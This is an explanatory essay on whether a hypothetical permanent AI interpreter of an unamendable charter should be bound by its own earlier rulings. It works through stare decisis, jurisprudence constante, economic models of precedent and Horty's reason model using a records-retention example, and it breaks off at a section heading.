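# Should a permanent AI interpreter be bound by its own earlier rulings?

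## What is a permanent AI interpreter, and what would it mean for it to follow its own rulings?

A permanent interpreter is a single AI system that decides what a founding text requires and is never replaced by a successor. The founding text is a charter or constitution that no one, including the interpreter, can amend. When two parties disagree about what the text requires of them, they bring the dispute to the interpreter, and no higher court can reverse its ruling.

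As its rulings accumulate, the interpreter needs a policy towards them. It can treat an earlier ruling as a reason to rule the same way now, which makes that ruling a self-precedent. Or it can give each case a fresh reading, deciding from the founding text and the facts alone, with no access to past rulings. Human courts have long faced a version of this choice and have settled it in different ways.

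### Where the scenario comes from

Nobody has built a permanent interpreter. The idea comes from writing on lock-in, the possibility that some feature of society becomes fixed for a very long time. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes how a dominant power might fix a constitution in place. The power would train an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any task a person can) to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would build its police and military machines to defer to that AGI whenever the constitution's meaning was unclear. It would also store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original to check that the working systems' goals hadn't changed. The essay compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means, instead of relying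 on the Supreme Court.

The comparison makes the interpreter's job sound easier than it is. The ghosts could report what they had in mind in 1787. But if they were asked about something they had never imagined, they would have to make a ruling, and the next litigant would want to know whether they would follow it.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that such an institution is feasible, though they don't claim it is likely. AGI systems would not age, and an institution could keep copies in so many places that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action would destroy them all. Finnveden and his coauthors call their arguments about storing information and fending off attack solid. They are less sure that the systems would keep pursuing the intended goals, because error correction protects stored data but does not prevent changes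 that come from processing the data correctly. An interpreter with a perfect copy of a text could therefore still come to read it differently.

The same authors expect that an institution with a very complex goal would centralise the job of interpreting it. A central interpreter can devote a lot of resources to interpreting the goal correctly, and where the text is unclear, it can make a judgement call that everyone else coordinates around. They also suggest starting a stored judge from scratch for each unclear case, which would be a kind of fresh reading. They concede that a central interpreter is a single point of failure.

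They also think a stable institution might do well to leave a few approved routes for change, such as democratic voting. The scenario here assumes those routes are closed. That is a severe assumption, because people who dislike a ruling can't amend the text it interprets, and only the interpreter can correct its own mistakes.

### A charter with one sentence

Suppose the founding text says, "Records about a person shall be kept no longer than is necessary." Cases under this provision differ in how long somebody kept a record, from 0 to 100 days. On the correct reading, the limit is 50 days. The interpreter does not know this limit, but it can estimate it from the wording, the purpose and the facts, and might arrive at 47 or 60.

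The 50-day limit is a stipulation. A real lawyer couldn't look it up, and a word like "necessary" may have no exact limit. In some real disputes, the legal arguments don't settle the answer, and more than one ruling would be acceptable. Fixing the limit at 50 days sets those disputes aside, so every ruling in the example is either right or wrong, and mistakes can be measured in days.

### Precedent in two directions

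Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) distinguishes vertical from horizontal precedent. Under vertical precedent, a court follows the rulings of courts above it, as a trial court follows an appeal court. Under horizontal precedent, a court follows its own earlier rulings simply because they came earlier. This doctrine is called stare decisis, Latin for standing by the thing decided. It means that a court should stand by a decision even when it now thinks the decision wrong, whether because new judges have joined or because the old ones have changed their minds. A permanent interpreter has no court above it, so all of its precedent is horizontal.

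Following a ruling because somebody made it is different from following it because it is right. Schauer gives the example of boiling an egg for six minutes, liking the result, and boiling the next one for six minutes too. He has learned from the first egg, but he isn't obliged to repeat what he did. His legal example is a 1960 decision in which the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce a car buyer's signed waiver of warranties because dealer and buyer had such unequal bargaining power. A judge in another state who rules the same way because she finds the reasoning convincing has learned from the case. A lower-court judge in New Jersey must follow the decision even if she thinks it mistaken. Under stare decisis, the New Jersey Supreme Court must also follow it ten years later, even if a new majority would have decided the other way.

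Grant Lamond, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, draws the same distinction using two kinds of authority. A ruling has theoretical authority when the way the court reached it gives good grounds for thinking it correct. It has practical authority when the ruling itself partly makes the law what it is. A permanent interpreter will presumably grant its old rulings some theoretical authority, since a careful system's past opinion is evidence, but that alone doesn't bind it to follow them. Whether it is bound becomes clear when it believes an earlier ruling was wrong. Suppose it once allowed 60 days, now estimates the limit at 50, and has to decide a 58-day case. The record-keeper wins if the interpreter follows stare decisis, but loses if it follows only the rulings it agrees with.

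Lamond also points out that this would be odd in a person, since individuals do not normally think a past decision commits them to deciding the same way again. They may have reason to repeat a decision that somebody has relied on, but otherwise they feel free to reconsider. Institutions often treat a past decision as itself a reason to decide the same way again. The permanent interpreter is hard to classify because it is a single decision-maker, like a person, but does the work of an institution.

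### Holding, distinguishing, overruling

Suppose the 60-day ruling said that a clinic may keep a patient's record for 60 days, and added that a bank could probably keep a record for 80. The rule about clinics is the holding, the legal rule that produces the outcome when the court applies it to the facts, and it binds later cases. The comment about banks is a dictum, a remark in passing that binds nobody.

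It can be hard to tell how far a holding reaches. Schauer uses a 1916 New York case that made Buick liable to a customer for a defective wheel, although the customer had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. The facts and the result do not show whether the rule covers Buicks, cars or consumer products generally, so Schauer looks to the reason the court gave. In the 60-day case, an interpreter that writes "anyone may keep" makes a broader rule than one that writes "a clinic may keep".

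Distinguishing means declining to apply an earlier ruling because the new case differs in a relevant way. A different number of days is not enough by itself. Suppose another clinic keeps a record for 55 days after the patient has asked for its deletion, and no patient had asked in the first case. The interpreter can rule against the second clinic and leave the first ruling intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out two limits on this technique. The new ruling must still give the same result in the old case, and the court may not base the distinction on a fact that was already present in the old case, since that would amount to calling the old decision wrong.

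When a court overrules an earlier ruling, it declares that the ruling was wrong and no longer states the law. The change normally applies to past events as well as future ones. Courts that can overrule themselves generally want more than a belief that the old decision was mistaken, and some require that it be plainly mistaken.

### One ruling or a settled line of them

The strong form of stare decisis is found in common-law systems such as those of England and the United States. Civil-law systems, which grew from Roman law and usually rest on written codes, treat past decisions differently. In France, for example, courts officially apply the law and do not make it. French judgments on civil wrongs must cite at least one of five short articles of the Civil Code. They do not mention earlier cases, although lawyers cite them to judges all the time.

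In many of these systems, a settled line of decisions carries weight under a doctrine known as *jurisprudence constante*. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, the Louisiana Supreme Court has explained that *jurisprudence constante* requires a series of decisions that all agree, whereas one decision can be enough for stare decisis. Such a series is highly persuasive, but it does not control the next case.

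Louisiana combines a civil code with American-style courts. Algero (2005), in *The Sources of Law and the Value of Precedent*, found that the state's lower courts in effect treat its supreme court's decisions as binding, regardless of what scholars say. The supreme court treats its own past decisions more loosely. It gives great weight to a consistent line of them, but its judges remain responsible for examining the enacted law themselves and may reject a precedent that misinterprets it. Algero thinks common-law and civil-law systems are both moving towards something like this middle position.

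A permanent interpreter has at least one policy available between always following its earlier rulings and ignoring them. Under it, the lone 60-day ruling would count for little. Twenty rulings allowing 60 days would count for a lot, but the interpreter could still go back to the word "necessary" and reject all twenty. However, agreement among twenty different judges is some evidence that their answer is right, because different people reached it, while twenty rulings by one system may only repeat a single opinion.

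### What changes when the court is one AI

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that current AI models closely resemble judges because both extend patterns from past material (training data for a model, precedent for a judge) to new situations. If he is right, legal theory can help here, but it was developed for courts with features that a permanent interpreter lacks.

Human courts often become more willing to reconsider a ruling when they gain new judges, who did not sign it and have no stake in it. A permanent AI interpreter gets no new judges, so it will disagree with an old ruling only if its own reading has changed, for example because it has new information or simply because its estimates vary.

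A permanent AI interpreter also has no colleagues, which may matter. Barber (2023), in *Why Precedent Works*, asks why judges feel coerced by precedent when a judge who wants to evade it can bend the facts, misread the old case or ignore it, and will rarely face a formal sanction. He answers that judges belong to groups, including the bench they sit on and the wider legal profession, which criticise members who handle precedent badly. Without a bench, an AI interpreter would face much less of that pressure. Lawyers could still complain about it, though whether their complaints would move it is an open question. There would also be no dissenting opinions, in which a judge on the losing side sets out the other answer for later courts to find.

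With a single interpreter, there are no rival courts, so nobody sees how a different rule would have worked out. Where there are separate legal systems, people can make that comparison. For example, some systems let parents recover the cost of raising a healthy child born after a negligently performed sterilisation, and others refuse, so anyone who doubts one answer can see how the other works in practice.

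The other differences are of scale. An AI could hear far more disputes than any human court, so its case base, the stock of past rulings that constrain a new one, would grow very fast. Many copies could also hear cases at once. Horizontal precedent ranks rulings by date, which doesn't work when two copies decide two 52-day cases in the same second and disagree. The system would need a rule for which ruling counts, and human courts offer little guidance on what that rule should be.

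### The dilemma

If the interpreter follows its own rulings, people can plan around them. A hospital that knows of the 60-day ruling can set its software to delete records on day 60. Its investment in that software is an example of reliance, the plans people make based on a ruling. Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court thought that in most matters it was more important to settle a question than to settle it correctly.

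If the interpreter reads the rule anew in each case, the hospital has much less guidance on how long it may keep records. Suppose the interpreter's estimates of the limit vary between 40 and 60 days. A hospital that keeps records for 30 days is safe, and one that keeps them for 70 will lose. Keeping them for 48 days, which the text in fact permits, might be allowed in March and prohibited in June. Reading the rule anew produces many errors, but none carries over into the next case.

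When an interpreter follows its own rulings, its errors carry over in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, an old mistake can persist unchanged. If the correct limit is 50 days but the interpreter allows 60 in its first case and stands by that ruling, the limit stays ten days too long, and everyone who keeps a record for between 51 and 60 days wins a case they should have lost.

Drift is a growing gap between the case law and what the founding text supports, and it can start from a correct ruling. Suppose the interpreter allows 50 days. A record-keeper at 53 days argues that three more can hardly matter, and wins. The next, at 56, compares his case with the one at 53. The interpreter bases each ruling on the one before it and never returns to the word "necessary". Overruling the first decision would fix the old mistake but would not help here, because the first decision was right. An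 interpreter that repeated its rulings exactly and never extended them would not drift, but it would keep its ten-day error for as long as the legal order lasted.

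## Which reasons for following precedent still hold when there is only one judge?

Courts let some wrong rulings stand because they think the benefits of following precedent outweigh the errors. Randy Kozel, a law professor, lists several of these benefits in *Settled Versus Right* (2017). Larsen's review of the book, *Supreme Court Norms of Impersonality*, summarises them as saving effort, treating similar cases alike, allowing for the limits of any one judge's understanding and giving judges who disagree some common ground. Larsen finds a further reason more compelling than any of these, that precedent makes it matter less who the judge is. Lawyers have traditionally considered predictability the most important reason for following precedent.

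Kozel was writing about the US Supreme Court. Some of his reasons for following precedent depend on nine justices sharing the work and new ones arriving every few years.

### Reasons that need several judges

In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled in *Payne v. Tennessee* that juries in death-penalty cases could hear about the victim. The ruling overturned two earlier decisions, the older of which was four years old. *Mostly Settled, but Right for Now* sides with Justice Thurgood Marshall, who complained in dissent that the majority had no new arguments. The Court's membership had changed in those four years, but neither the law nor anyone's understanding of the facts had. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, later warned that if changing judges changes the law, "it is not even clear what law is". Wyatt (2023) quotes this warning in the article *A Matter of Personal Precedent*.

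Stare decisis exists partly to keep the law from changing whenever a court's membership does. When a new justice follows a decision she would have voted against, she treats the court as one body that continues through time. A permanent interpreter already is one, so this reason doesn't apply to it. Neither does the need for common ground among judges. Kozel wanted a doctrine of precedent that justices could share while disagreeing about how to read the Constitution, but a lone interpreter has no colleagues to share it with.

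Another explanation treats stare decisis as a bargain. In *Stare Decisis and Judicial Log-Rolls*, Cameron and Kornhauser (2015) imagine a bench split into two factions, where each case goes at random to a judge from one or the other. The judges care about the outcome of every case, including those they don't decide.

Their worked example carries over to the records charter. Suppose a strict faction puts the limit at 40 days and a lenient faction puts it at 60. When a case is decided against a faction's view, that faction's loss is the number of days between the case and its own limit. Four cases arrive, at 45, 45, 55 and 55 days, and the factions take turns, so each decides one case of each length. If they follow their own views, the strict judges forbid both of theirs and the lenient judges allow both of theirs. The lenient faction loses 15 on the 45-day record that the strict judges forbade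 and 5 on the 55-day one, a total of 20. The strict faction also loses 20. If both factions apply a limit of 50 days instead, the strict faction loses 5 on each of the two 45-day records, which are now allowed, and the lenient faction loses 5 on each of the two 55-day records, which are now forbidden. Each faction's total loss falls to 10.

Each faction has given up cases it cares about a little in return for cases it cares about a lot. Either could still do better today by breaking the deal, so the deal lasts only if the judges value future cases enough to keep it. Cameron and Kornhauser find that the deal is more valuable, and easier to sustain, the further apart the factions are. With only one faction, there is no one to trade with. They also describe a 1994 model by Rasmusen in which each judge follows her predecessors so that her successors will follow her. An interpreter with no predecessors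 or successors doesn't have this reason to follow precedent.

If the interpreter knows its readings vary, it should pool them rather than bargain with itself as two factions would, because all of them are attempts at the same answer. For example, it might estimate the limit at 45 days in one hearing and 55 in another. How much it gains by pooling these estimates depends on how good its old rulings are as evidence.

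### What an old ruling is worth as evidence

A judge who knows her own limits has reason to respect her predecessors, because they may have noticed something she missed. This reason is strongest when their mistakes are unrelated to hers. Suppose a typical reading of the records provision is off from the true limit by six days. The average of twenty readings with independent errors would be off by about 1.3 days.

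Twenty readings by one system won't do nearly so well, because they share the same training and the same habits of reading. In statistical terms, if σ is the typical error of one reading and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, the average of n readings has a typical error of

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

With ρ at 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, twenty readings miss by about 5.4 days. A thousand would do hardly any better.

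An earlier ruling by the same interpreter can still deserve considerable weight, because the earlier case may have had better lawyers and more witnesses. A ruling from the first years of the legal order may rest on testimony from people who wrote the founding text, or on facts about record-keeping at the time that nobody can now recover. The interpreter should keep the testimony as well as the ruling, but it may not be able to repeat the questioning that led it to believe one witness over another.

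Old rulings can also help the interpreter check itself. If it now reads the same provision differently, on the same facts and with no new argument, something in the interpreter may have changed. That is a reason to investigate before ruling, but it doesn't settle which reading is better.

Stare decisis would go further and require the interpreter to follow the 60-day ruling even if, after weighing all this evidence, it was still confident that the limit is 50 days.

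### Equal treatment, planning and saved effort

Suppose two clinics each keep a record for 55 days, and the interpreter clears one in March and condemns the other in June. The second clinic has a grievance, perhaps a stronger one than if two different judges had ruled. People put up with some variation between judges because a large legal system needs many of them, but that reason doesn't apply when the same judge decided both cases.

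Equal treatment supports following precedent only in some cases, though, because an interpreter that reads the text correctly both times will treat the clinics equally without it. Where the text leaves more than one acceptable answer, equal treatment is a good reason to keep whichever answer came first. But if the March ruling was wrong, repeating it in June treats the clinics equally but wrongs a second patient, whose record the clinic should have deleted on day 50. This problem is no greater for one judge than for nine, so equal treatment is still a reason for a single judge to follow precedent, although there may be other ways to get consistency.

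The need to plan is another reason that still holds. If anything, a permanent interpreter that keeps to its rulings is easier to plan around than a human court, because a hospital looking thirty years ahead doesn't have to wonder who the future judges will be.

People rely on a ruling because they expect the interpreter to stand by it. If it had announced from the start that any ruling might change, a prudent hospital would have kept its records for a shorter time or bought insurance. Reliance therefore gives the interpreter a strong reason to honour expectations it has encouraged, but a weaker reason to encourage them in the first place.

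The other complication is that precedent is only one way to make a court predictable. The 2011 version of *Why Stare Decisis?*, an economic model of precedent by Anderlini, Felli and Riboni, remarks that fully rational people who know what the court knows can forecast its rulings without precedent. Real litigants are neither fully rational nor that well informed. But a hospital that could put its case to a copy of the interpreter in advance, and count on the original to answer the same way, would have most of the predictability it needs.

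Saving effort is a weaker reason for an AI to follow precedent than for a human court. A human judge who reopened every question would finish few cases, while an AI could reread a short charter each time with little effort. Precedent can still reduce the parties' legal costs, because they are more likely to settle or never sue when they can predict from a past ruling who would win. This saving comes from predictability, so it shouldn't count as a separate benefit.

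### Restraint, and the temptation to be lenient

Precedent is also supposed to restrain judges. Johnson, in a note for the *UC Davis Law Review*, says it is meant to avoid arbitrary discretion and so distinguish courts from legislatures. On a human court, the restraint comes from other people's decisions. Kozel similarly says that precedent makes a judge's personal characteristics less important to anyone's rights. Precedent has the opposite effect when an interpreter follows only its own rulings, because any peculiarity in its first reading becomes part of the law.

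Having to follow its own rulings still restrains a single interpreter, which can't easily invent a ground to favour one party if later parties will cite the same ground. Benjamin Cardozo, who later sat on the Supreme Court, wrote in 1921 that a judge who fashions law for the litigants before him "will be fashioning it for others". People disagree about how much this restrains a court with nobody above it. *Precedent as Permission* quotes Schauer, who came to speak of the "weakness, verging on impotence" of stare decisis.

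The economic model gives restraint a more exact meaning. *Why Stare Decisis?* (Anderlini, Felli and Riboni, 2013), which presents a later version of the model, begins with the fact that courts rule after the parties have acted. In a patent case, for example, strong patents are useful before the research is done because they give firms a reason to do it. By the time of the lawsuit, the firm has done the research and paid for it, and society gains if the court lets competitors in. A well-meaning court that looks only at the case in front of it will therefore be too lenient. The records charter could produce the same temptation. Suppose a clinic has kept a file for 58 days, nobody has come to harm, and a penalty can't undo the delay. If the interpreter is lenient, other clinics will expect the same and be slower to delete their files.

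The model has an endless series of courts, each of which decides one case and then disappears. They all have the same preferences, and each can be tough or lenient. Before the parties act, a tough ruling looks better, but once they have acted, a lenient one does. Precedent covers a share τ of the possible cases, and in those the court must be tough. In the rest it is free to choose. If a free court chooses to be tough, τ rises and precedent will bind later courts more often, whereas a lenient ruling leaves τ unchanged.

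Each court also cares about future cases, and it views them from before the fact, since those parties haven't acted yet. It gives them less weight the further off they are, according to a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Without stare decisis a ruling has no effect on later ones, so every court is lenient. With it, toughness can pay. If later courts will be lenient whenever they are free, a tough ruling today is worth its cost when

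(1 − δ) × (today's gain from leniency) < δ × (the rise in τ) × (the gain from toughness in a future case).

The economists give an example in which leniency today gains 5, toughness in a future case gains 10, δ is 0.8, and each tough ruling moves τ to its square root. The left side is then 1 and the right side is 8 times the rise in τ, so a tough ruling is worthwhile only if it raises τ by more than one eighth. Precedent starts out covering about 32% of cases. One tough ruling raises this to 56%, and a second raises it to 75%. A third would raise it only to about 87%, a rise of slightly less than an eighth, so no court chooses to make one. Case law therefore stops short of the efficient rule, and from then on courts are tough in the three-quarters of cases where precedent binds them and lenient in the rest.

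Getting even that far may be slow. Each free court would rather be lenient today and leave the tough ruling to the next one, since later cases would benefit about as much. The courts therefore choose between the two at random. In the example, the probability that a free court is tough is about 18% before the first step and about 10% before the second.

The temptation can remain when one judge replaces the series. The courts in the model are identical, and Anderlini and colleagues note that they would agree on everything if they could all meet at the same time. They disagree only because each sees its own case after the fact and the others' cases beforehand. A single long-lived judge who looks at cases this way is like someone who plans every month to start saving the next month.

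So the temptation comes from caring about the welfare of the parties in court, not from changing judges. An interpreter that asks only what the founding text requires has no motive to be lenient with the 58-day clinic. Anderlini and colleagues recognise this kind of exception when they discuss a rival model, whose appeal judges avoid the problem because they have no stake in the outcome of the current case. It may be hard to build an interpreter that detached, particularly when the text contains a word like "necessary", which gives the interpreter reason to weigh consequences.

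Permanence helps in one respect, because the discount factor can also represent the chance that the same kind of case will recur. An interpreter that hears all of a society's disputes can expect it to. If the discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.8 and the other numbers stay the same, tough rulings remain worthwhile until precedent covers about 99% of cases, rather than about 73%.

These results depend on the generous assumptions that the courts know which ruling is better and that τ can only move toward toughness. Precedent does well in the model because it always pushes in the right direction. The model's target is also economic efficiency, which may not be what the founding text requires.

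The evidence from real courts is mixed. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer tracked 35 years of American rulings on the economic loss rule, which stops people from suing in tort (the law of civil wrongs) over purely financial losses. For about twenty years, some states' courts moved towards the rule, which the researchers regard as efficient. In the early 1990s, appeal courts began to accept more and more exceptions. Anderlini and colleagues see some support for their model in this, but they admit that the model predicts that case law will settle, and the law on economic loss did not.

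### What would hold the interpreter to its promise?

In the model, a court has no choice but to follow precedent whenever it applies. On a bench with factions, a judge who breaks an agreement to follow precedent can expect the other side to stop keeping it. A lone interpreter can't retaliate against itself, and it can release itself at any time from a promise it made to itself.

The public might supply some of the discipline. Suppose hospitals set their software to follow the interpreter's rulings only while it stands by them. After one unexplained reversal, they begin deleting everything at 30 days to be safe, and lose information that the charter allows them to keep. An interpreter that cares about that loss has a reason to be consistent. Similarly, in Phelan's 2006 model of taxation, which Anderlini and colleagues compare with their own, an opportunistic government may keep taxes low to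 build its reputation. But reputation is a weaker discipline when nobody can take their disputes elsewhere. It also works only if the public can tell a broken promise from an honest distinction between two cases, which even lawyers find difficult.

To bind the interpreter from outside, designers could have the officials or machines that carry out its rulings reject any that contradict an earlier one. Someone would then have to decide whether two rulings contradict each other, and whoever did that would become a higher court, which the scenario rules out.

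The remaining reason is habit. Larsen thinks that unwritten, unenforced norms restrain Supreme Court justices, and compares this to a dog that stays put in the park because it is used to the leash, though no one is holding the other end. Training might give an AI interpreter a similar habit of standing by its rulings. But that habit would have to last as long as the legal order without colleagues to reinforce it, and we have no experience of anything like that.

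### A judge bound by her own views

The closest existing study of such a judge is *Personal Precedent at the Supreme Court* (2023) by Richard Re, a law professor at the University of Virginia. Re defines personal precedent as a judge's presumptive adherence to her own previously expressed views of the law. Because the adherence is only presumptive, she can still change her mind. According to Wyatt, the views can come from law review articles, speeches and confirmation hearings as well as court opinions.

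Re argues that personal precedent both supports and limits ordinary precedent. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court preserved the constitutional right to abortion but adopted a new test for restrictions on it, which asked whether they placed an "undue burden" on women. The controlling opinion cited six earlier opinions by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor in support of the test, so one justice's record helped to preserve a vulnerable precedent. Thirty years later, in *Dobbs*, a Court with different members overruled *Casey*. Re uses *Dobbs* to illustrate how far the Court's precedents depend on the justices' personal ones.

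Re considers it largely inevitable that justices follow their own past views. Some questions are open, and a justice sees some old precedents as products of prejudice or confusion, so she has to rely on her own views. Once she has stated them in public, she has her integrity and legacy to protect. According to a University of Virginia account of Re's article, nobody wants to look like a flip-flopper.

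He also thinks it is often useful, because a judge with a consistent record is easier to predict, which helps people settle disputes and shortens litigation. A later article, *A Law unto Oneself* (Re 2024), describes a Supreme Court hearing at which the advocate Paul Clement told Justice Clarence Thomas that he wouldn't be making his current argument if Thomas were the only judge. Clement then offered an argument based on Thomas's own past opinions. In the same article, Re even claims that each judge's publicly known rules of decision are the law for that judge, and so part of the law of the whole system.

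A permanent interpreter would fit this theory better than any justice does. Clement had to persuade a majority of nine people with nine different records. He would have only one record to study if he argued before the interpreter, and the interpreter's personal precedents would be the law. The argument for inevitability applies less fully. The interpreter will certainly face open questions and have to form views on them, but whether it would then defend those views out of something like pride depends on how its makers build it.

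Larsen is the best-known critic of the practice, which she calls "self stare decisis". Her main examples are justices who keep repeating an old dissent. William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall stated more than 2,100 times that the death penalty was unconstitutional. Larsen objects when justices dissent again only because they dissented before, at a time when nobody is proposing to overrule anything, but not when they vote to overrule a precedent they think is wrong. She prefers the approach of the second Justice Harlan, who disliked *Miranda*, which requires police to warn suspects of their rights, but routinely joined opinions that applied it.

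Much of this complaint is that judges are loyal to themselves at the expense of the court, and that part does not apply to an interpreter that is the whole court. The charge of stubbornness still applies, because the interpreter has no colleagues to outvote it. Brennan and Marshall's stubbornness about the death penalty did not stop executions, because the other justices outvoted them. If the interpreter is stubborn about its 60-day ruling, every clinic may keep its records for 60 days. Re himself lists obstinacy among the things that reforms to a system of such judges should avoid.

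One reform he has raised is voluntary term limits, which a permanent interpreter can't have. Another is for justices to create less personal precedent, which the interpreter could do fairly easily. In the 60-day clinic case, it could have left out its unnecessary remark about banks, and it would then have had no earlier view about them to defend. But the banks would have gone without guidance they would have liked.

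A court can also avoid restraint by ruling narrowly. In the 2011 version of Anderlini and colleagues' model, each court chooses how broad its ruling will be. Once precedent has stopped developing, a court that is free to be lenient confines its ruling to the facts of the case, so it can favour the parties before it without affecting later cases.

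## How does one ruling constrain the next?

An interpreter that intends to follow its own rulings still has to work out what each one commits it to. Suppose, leaving aside the 50-day limit, that whether it is "necessary" to keep a record depends on several facts about the record. A hospital has a record that its doctors still use, and the patient has agreed that the hospital may keep it, but the record is old, which counts against keeping it. The interpreter allows the hospital to keep the record and gives the medical use as its reason.

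Another hospital then brings a record just as old and useful, but its patient never consented. Whether the first ruling settles this case depends on which part of it is binding.

### Rules and their exceptions

The most familiar answer is that the first ruling laid down a rule: "A hospital may keep a record that has a medical use." The record without consent fits the rule, so the hospital may keep it. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, calls this the rule model in *The Logic of Precedent* (2025). In the model's strict form, the rule governs every later case it fits, unless the court overrules it.

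Strict rules are easy to apply but hard to write well. The interpreter had no reason to think about sensitive records when it ruled on the first one, so its rule has no exception for them. Many legal theorists would let a later court narrow such a rule. According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, the court may only add restrictions, and the narrowed rule must still give the same result in the first case and in later cases that relied on the rule. The interpreter could add "unless the record is sensitive", but not "if the record is recent", because the first record was old.

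These conditions are puzzling, though, because a court that thinks it can improve a rule has no obvious reason to make only the improvements that meet them. Lamond (2005), in *Do precedents create rules?*, argued that precedents do not create rules, partly because distinguishing fits badly with how rules normally work. On his account, a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, and later courts must treat that decision as correct.

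### Results alone

Under the result model, only the facts and outcome of a past ruling matter, not the court's explanation. The ruling binds only where the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. That is, the new case must contain every fact that favoured the winner and add no fact that favours the loser.

The record without consent fails this test because it has the medical use but lacks the consent. The hospital's claim is therefore weaker than the one that succeeded, and the interpreter may decide either way. If the record had come with consent and also been recent, the interpreter would have had to let the hospital keep it.

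Even a judge who distrusts precedent would find the result model hard to object to, since anyone who accepts that the weaker claim deserved to win must accept that the stronger one does too. But it does little to help people plan. A hospital lawyer who read the interpreter's opinion would have expected medical use to be enough, and she would have been wrong to rely on that.

### Ranking the reasons

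*Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (Horty 2011) develops Lamond's proposal into the "reason model". In this model, a court's decision shows which considerations the court thinks more important, and later courts must not contradict that ranking.

The definition is short. Let E be the set of facts that favoured erasing the first record, and let R be the reason the interpreter gave for keeping it. The ruling ranks a reason V for keeping a record above a reason U for erasing it whenever

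U ⊆ E and R ⊆ V.

U must use only facts from the first case, and V must include the reason that decided that case. A new decision is allowed if adding it to the case base does not leave two reasons each ranked above the other.

In the first case, E contains only the record's age and R is the medical use, so the interpreter has ranked medical use above age. Age is also the only reason available for ordering the other hospital to erase its record. Ordering erasure for that reason would rank age above medical use and contradict the first ruling, so the interpreter must let the hospital keep the record. The missing consent makes no difference, because the interpreter did not rely on consent in the first ruling.

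Suppose the record without consent is also sensitive, perhaps because it describes a psychiatric illness. The interpreter may order the hospital to erase it and give the sensitivity as its reason. That ruling would rank sensitivity above medical use and keep medical use above age. It would not contradict the first ruling, because the first case did not involve a sensitive record. The interpreter could also let the hospital keep the record, which would rank medical use above sensitivity. But it may not order the hospital to erase the record because of age alone.

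Distinguishing a case in this way creates new constraints. If the interpreter orders a record erased because it is sensitive, it must also order erasure of a recent sensitive record that has a medical use, since its reason did not depend on age. If the patient has consented to the record being kept, the interpreter can rule either way, because it has ranked sensitivity above medical use but not above medical use and consent together.

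*Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (Horty 2015) proves that two apparently different models of constraint are equivalent. In one, courts narrow rules by adding exceptions, and in the other, they rank reasons. The equivalence helps explain Raz's conditions, because a court that respects them keeps its ranking of reasons consistent.

Horty also uses the model to defend precedent as a sensible way for courts with different values to build a shared ranking, one case at a time. That defence barely applies to a permanent interpreter, which has no other courts' values to combine with its own. The interpreter can still use the model's logic to check whether a new ruling would contradict an old one.

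### Rewriting an old reason

Suppose the interpreter now regrets its first ruling and wants the hospital to erase the non-sensitive record it holds without consent. The interpreter could claim that the first ruling depended on both medical use and consent. That ruling would then not apply to this record, and the interpreter could order the hospital to erase it.

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, calls this move restrictive reinterpretation. The British House of Lords, for example, once used it to avoid a doctrine that employers were not liable when one employee injured another. It read earlier cases as covering only employees engaged in the same activity.

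Lamond treats rewriting an old reason as a common way of distinguishing a case, and thinks that for most purposes it doesn't matter whether we call it distinguishing or reinterpretation. Horty regards it as overruling. Mullins takes a middle position and calls it constrained overruling. When the interpreter distinguishes a case, it adds to its ranking of reasons and removes nothing. When it rewrites its old reason, it no longer ranks medical use alone above age, but it still ranks medical use and consent together above age. Overruling the case outright would remove that second ranking too.

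The interpreter could avoid the problem by counting the lack of consent as a fact against keeping the record, and then distinguish the case in the ordinary way. That seems reasonable here, but Mullins points out that it doesn't work in general. In a trade secrets dispute, bribing a rival's employee counts against a company, but the absence of a bribe doesn't count in its favour. If the file contains nothing about consent, the interpreter would also have to decide whether to treat the missing information as a refusal.

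Mullins proves that if courts may reinterpret without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model. A court could confine each precedent to its facts until the reasons it had given no longer constrained anyone. This danger is greater with a permanent interpreter than with a bench of judges, because the interpreter wrote the old opinion itself and can claim to know what the opinion meant, and it has no colleagues to object.

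Mullins answers that stated reasons may still constrain courts informally. As later decisions apply a precedent, one reading of it becomes more prominent and harder to avoid. The facts of those later decisions can also rule out a reinterpretation. Suppose the interpreter had let the other hospital keep its record. The interpreter could not later claim that this ruling depended on consent, because the patient never gave any. Rulings on varied facts are therefore harder to reinterpret than the same number of rulings on nearly identical facts.

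### When past rulings already conflict

Horty's basic definition assumes that past rulings are consistent. If they were not, every new decision would fail the test, because adding a ruling cannot remove an existing contradiction. An interpreter that hears millions of cases will probably contradict itself, so it needs a version of the model that allows for contradictions. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* studies a generalisation that Horty suggested and finds that it still gives sensible results when past rulings conflict.

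When two precedents conflict, courts usually follow the more recent decision of the higher court. A court can overrule its own earlier decision only if it is not bound by its own decisions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) aims to formalise these rules so that people can check whether software that predicts legal outcomes respects precedent.

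When the same court issues two conflicting rulings, rank can't determine which one prevails. The later ruling prevails if the interpreter is free to overrule itself, but if the interpreter is bound by its own rulings, it had no authority to make the later one.

Dates can also fail to settle which ruling prevails. Di Florio and colleagues allow two cases from the same day, or even the same week, to count as simultaneous, because a court cannot follow reasons that nobody has published yet. Neither case then binds the other. On this approach, the two copies of the interpreter that disagree about 52-day records both acted properly, but neither ruling prevails in the next such case.

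### How quickly freedom runs out

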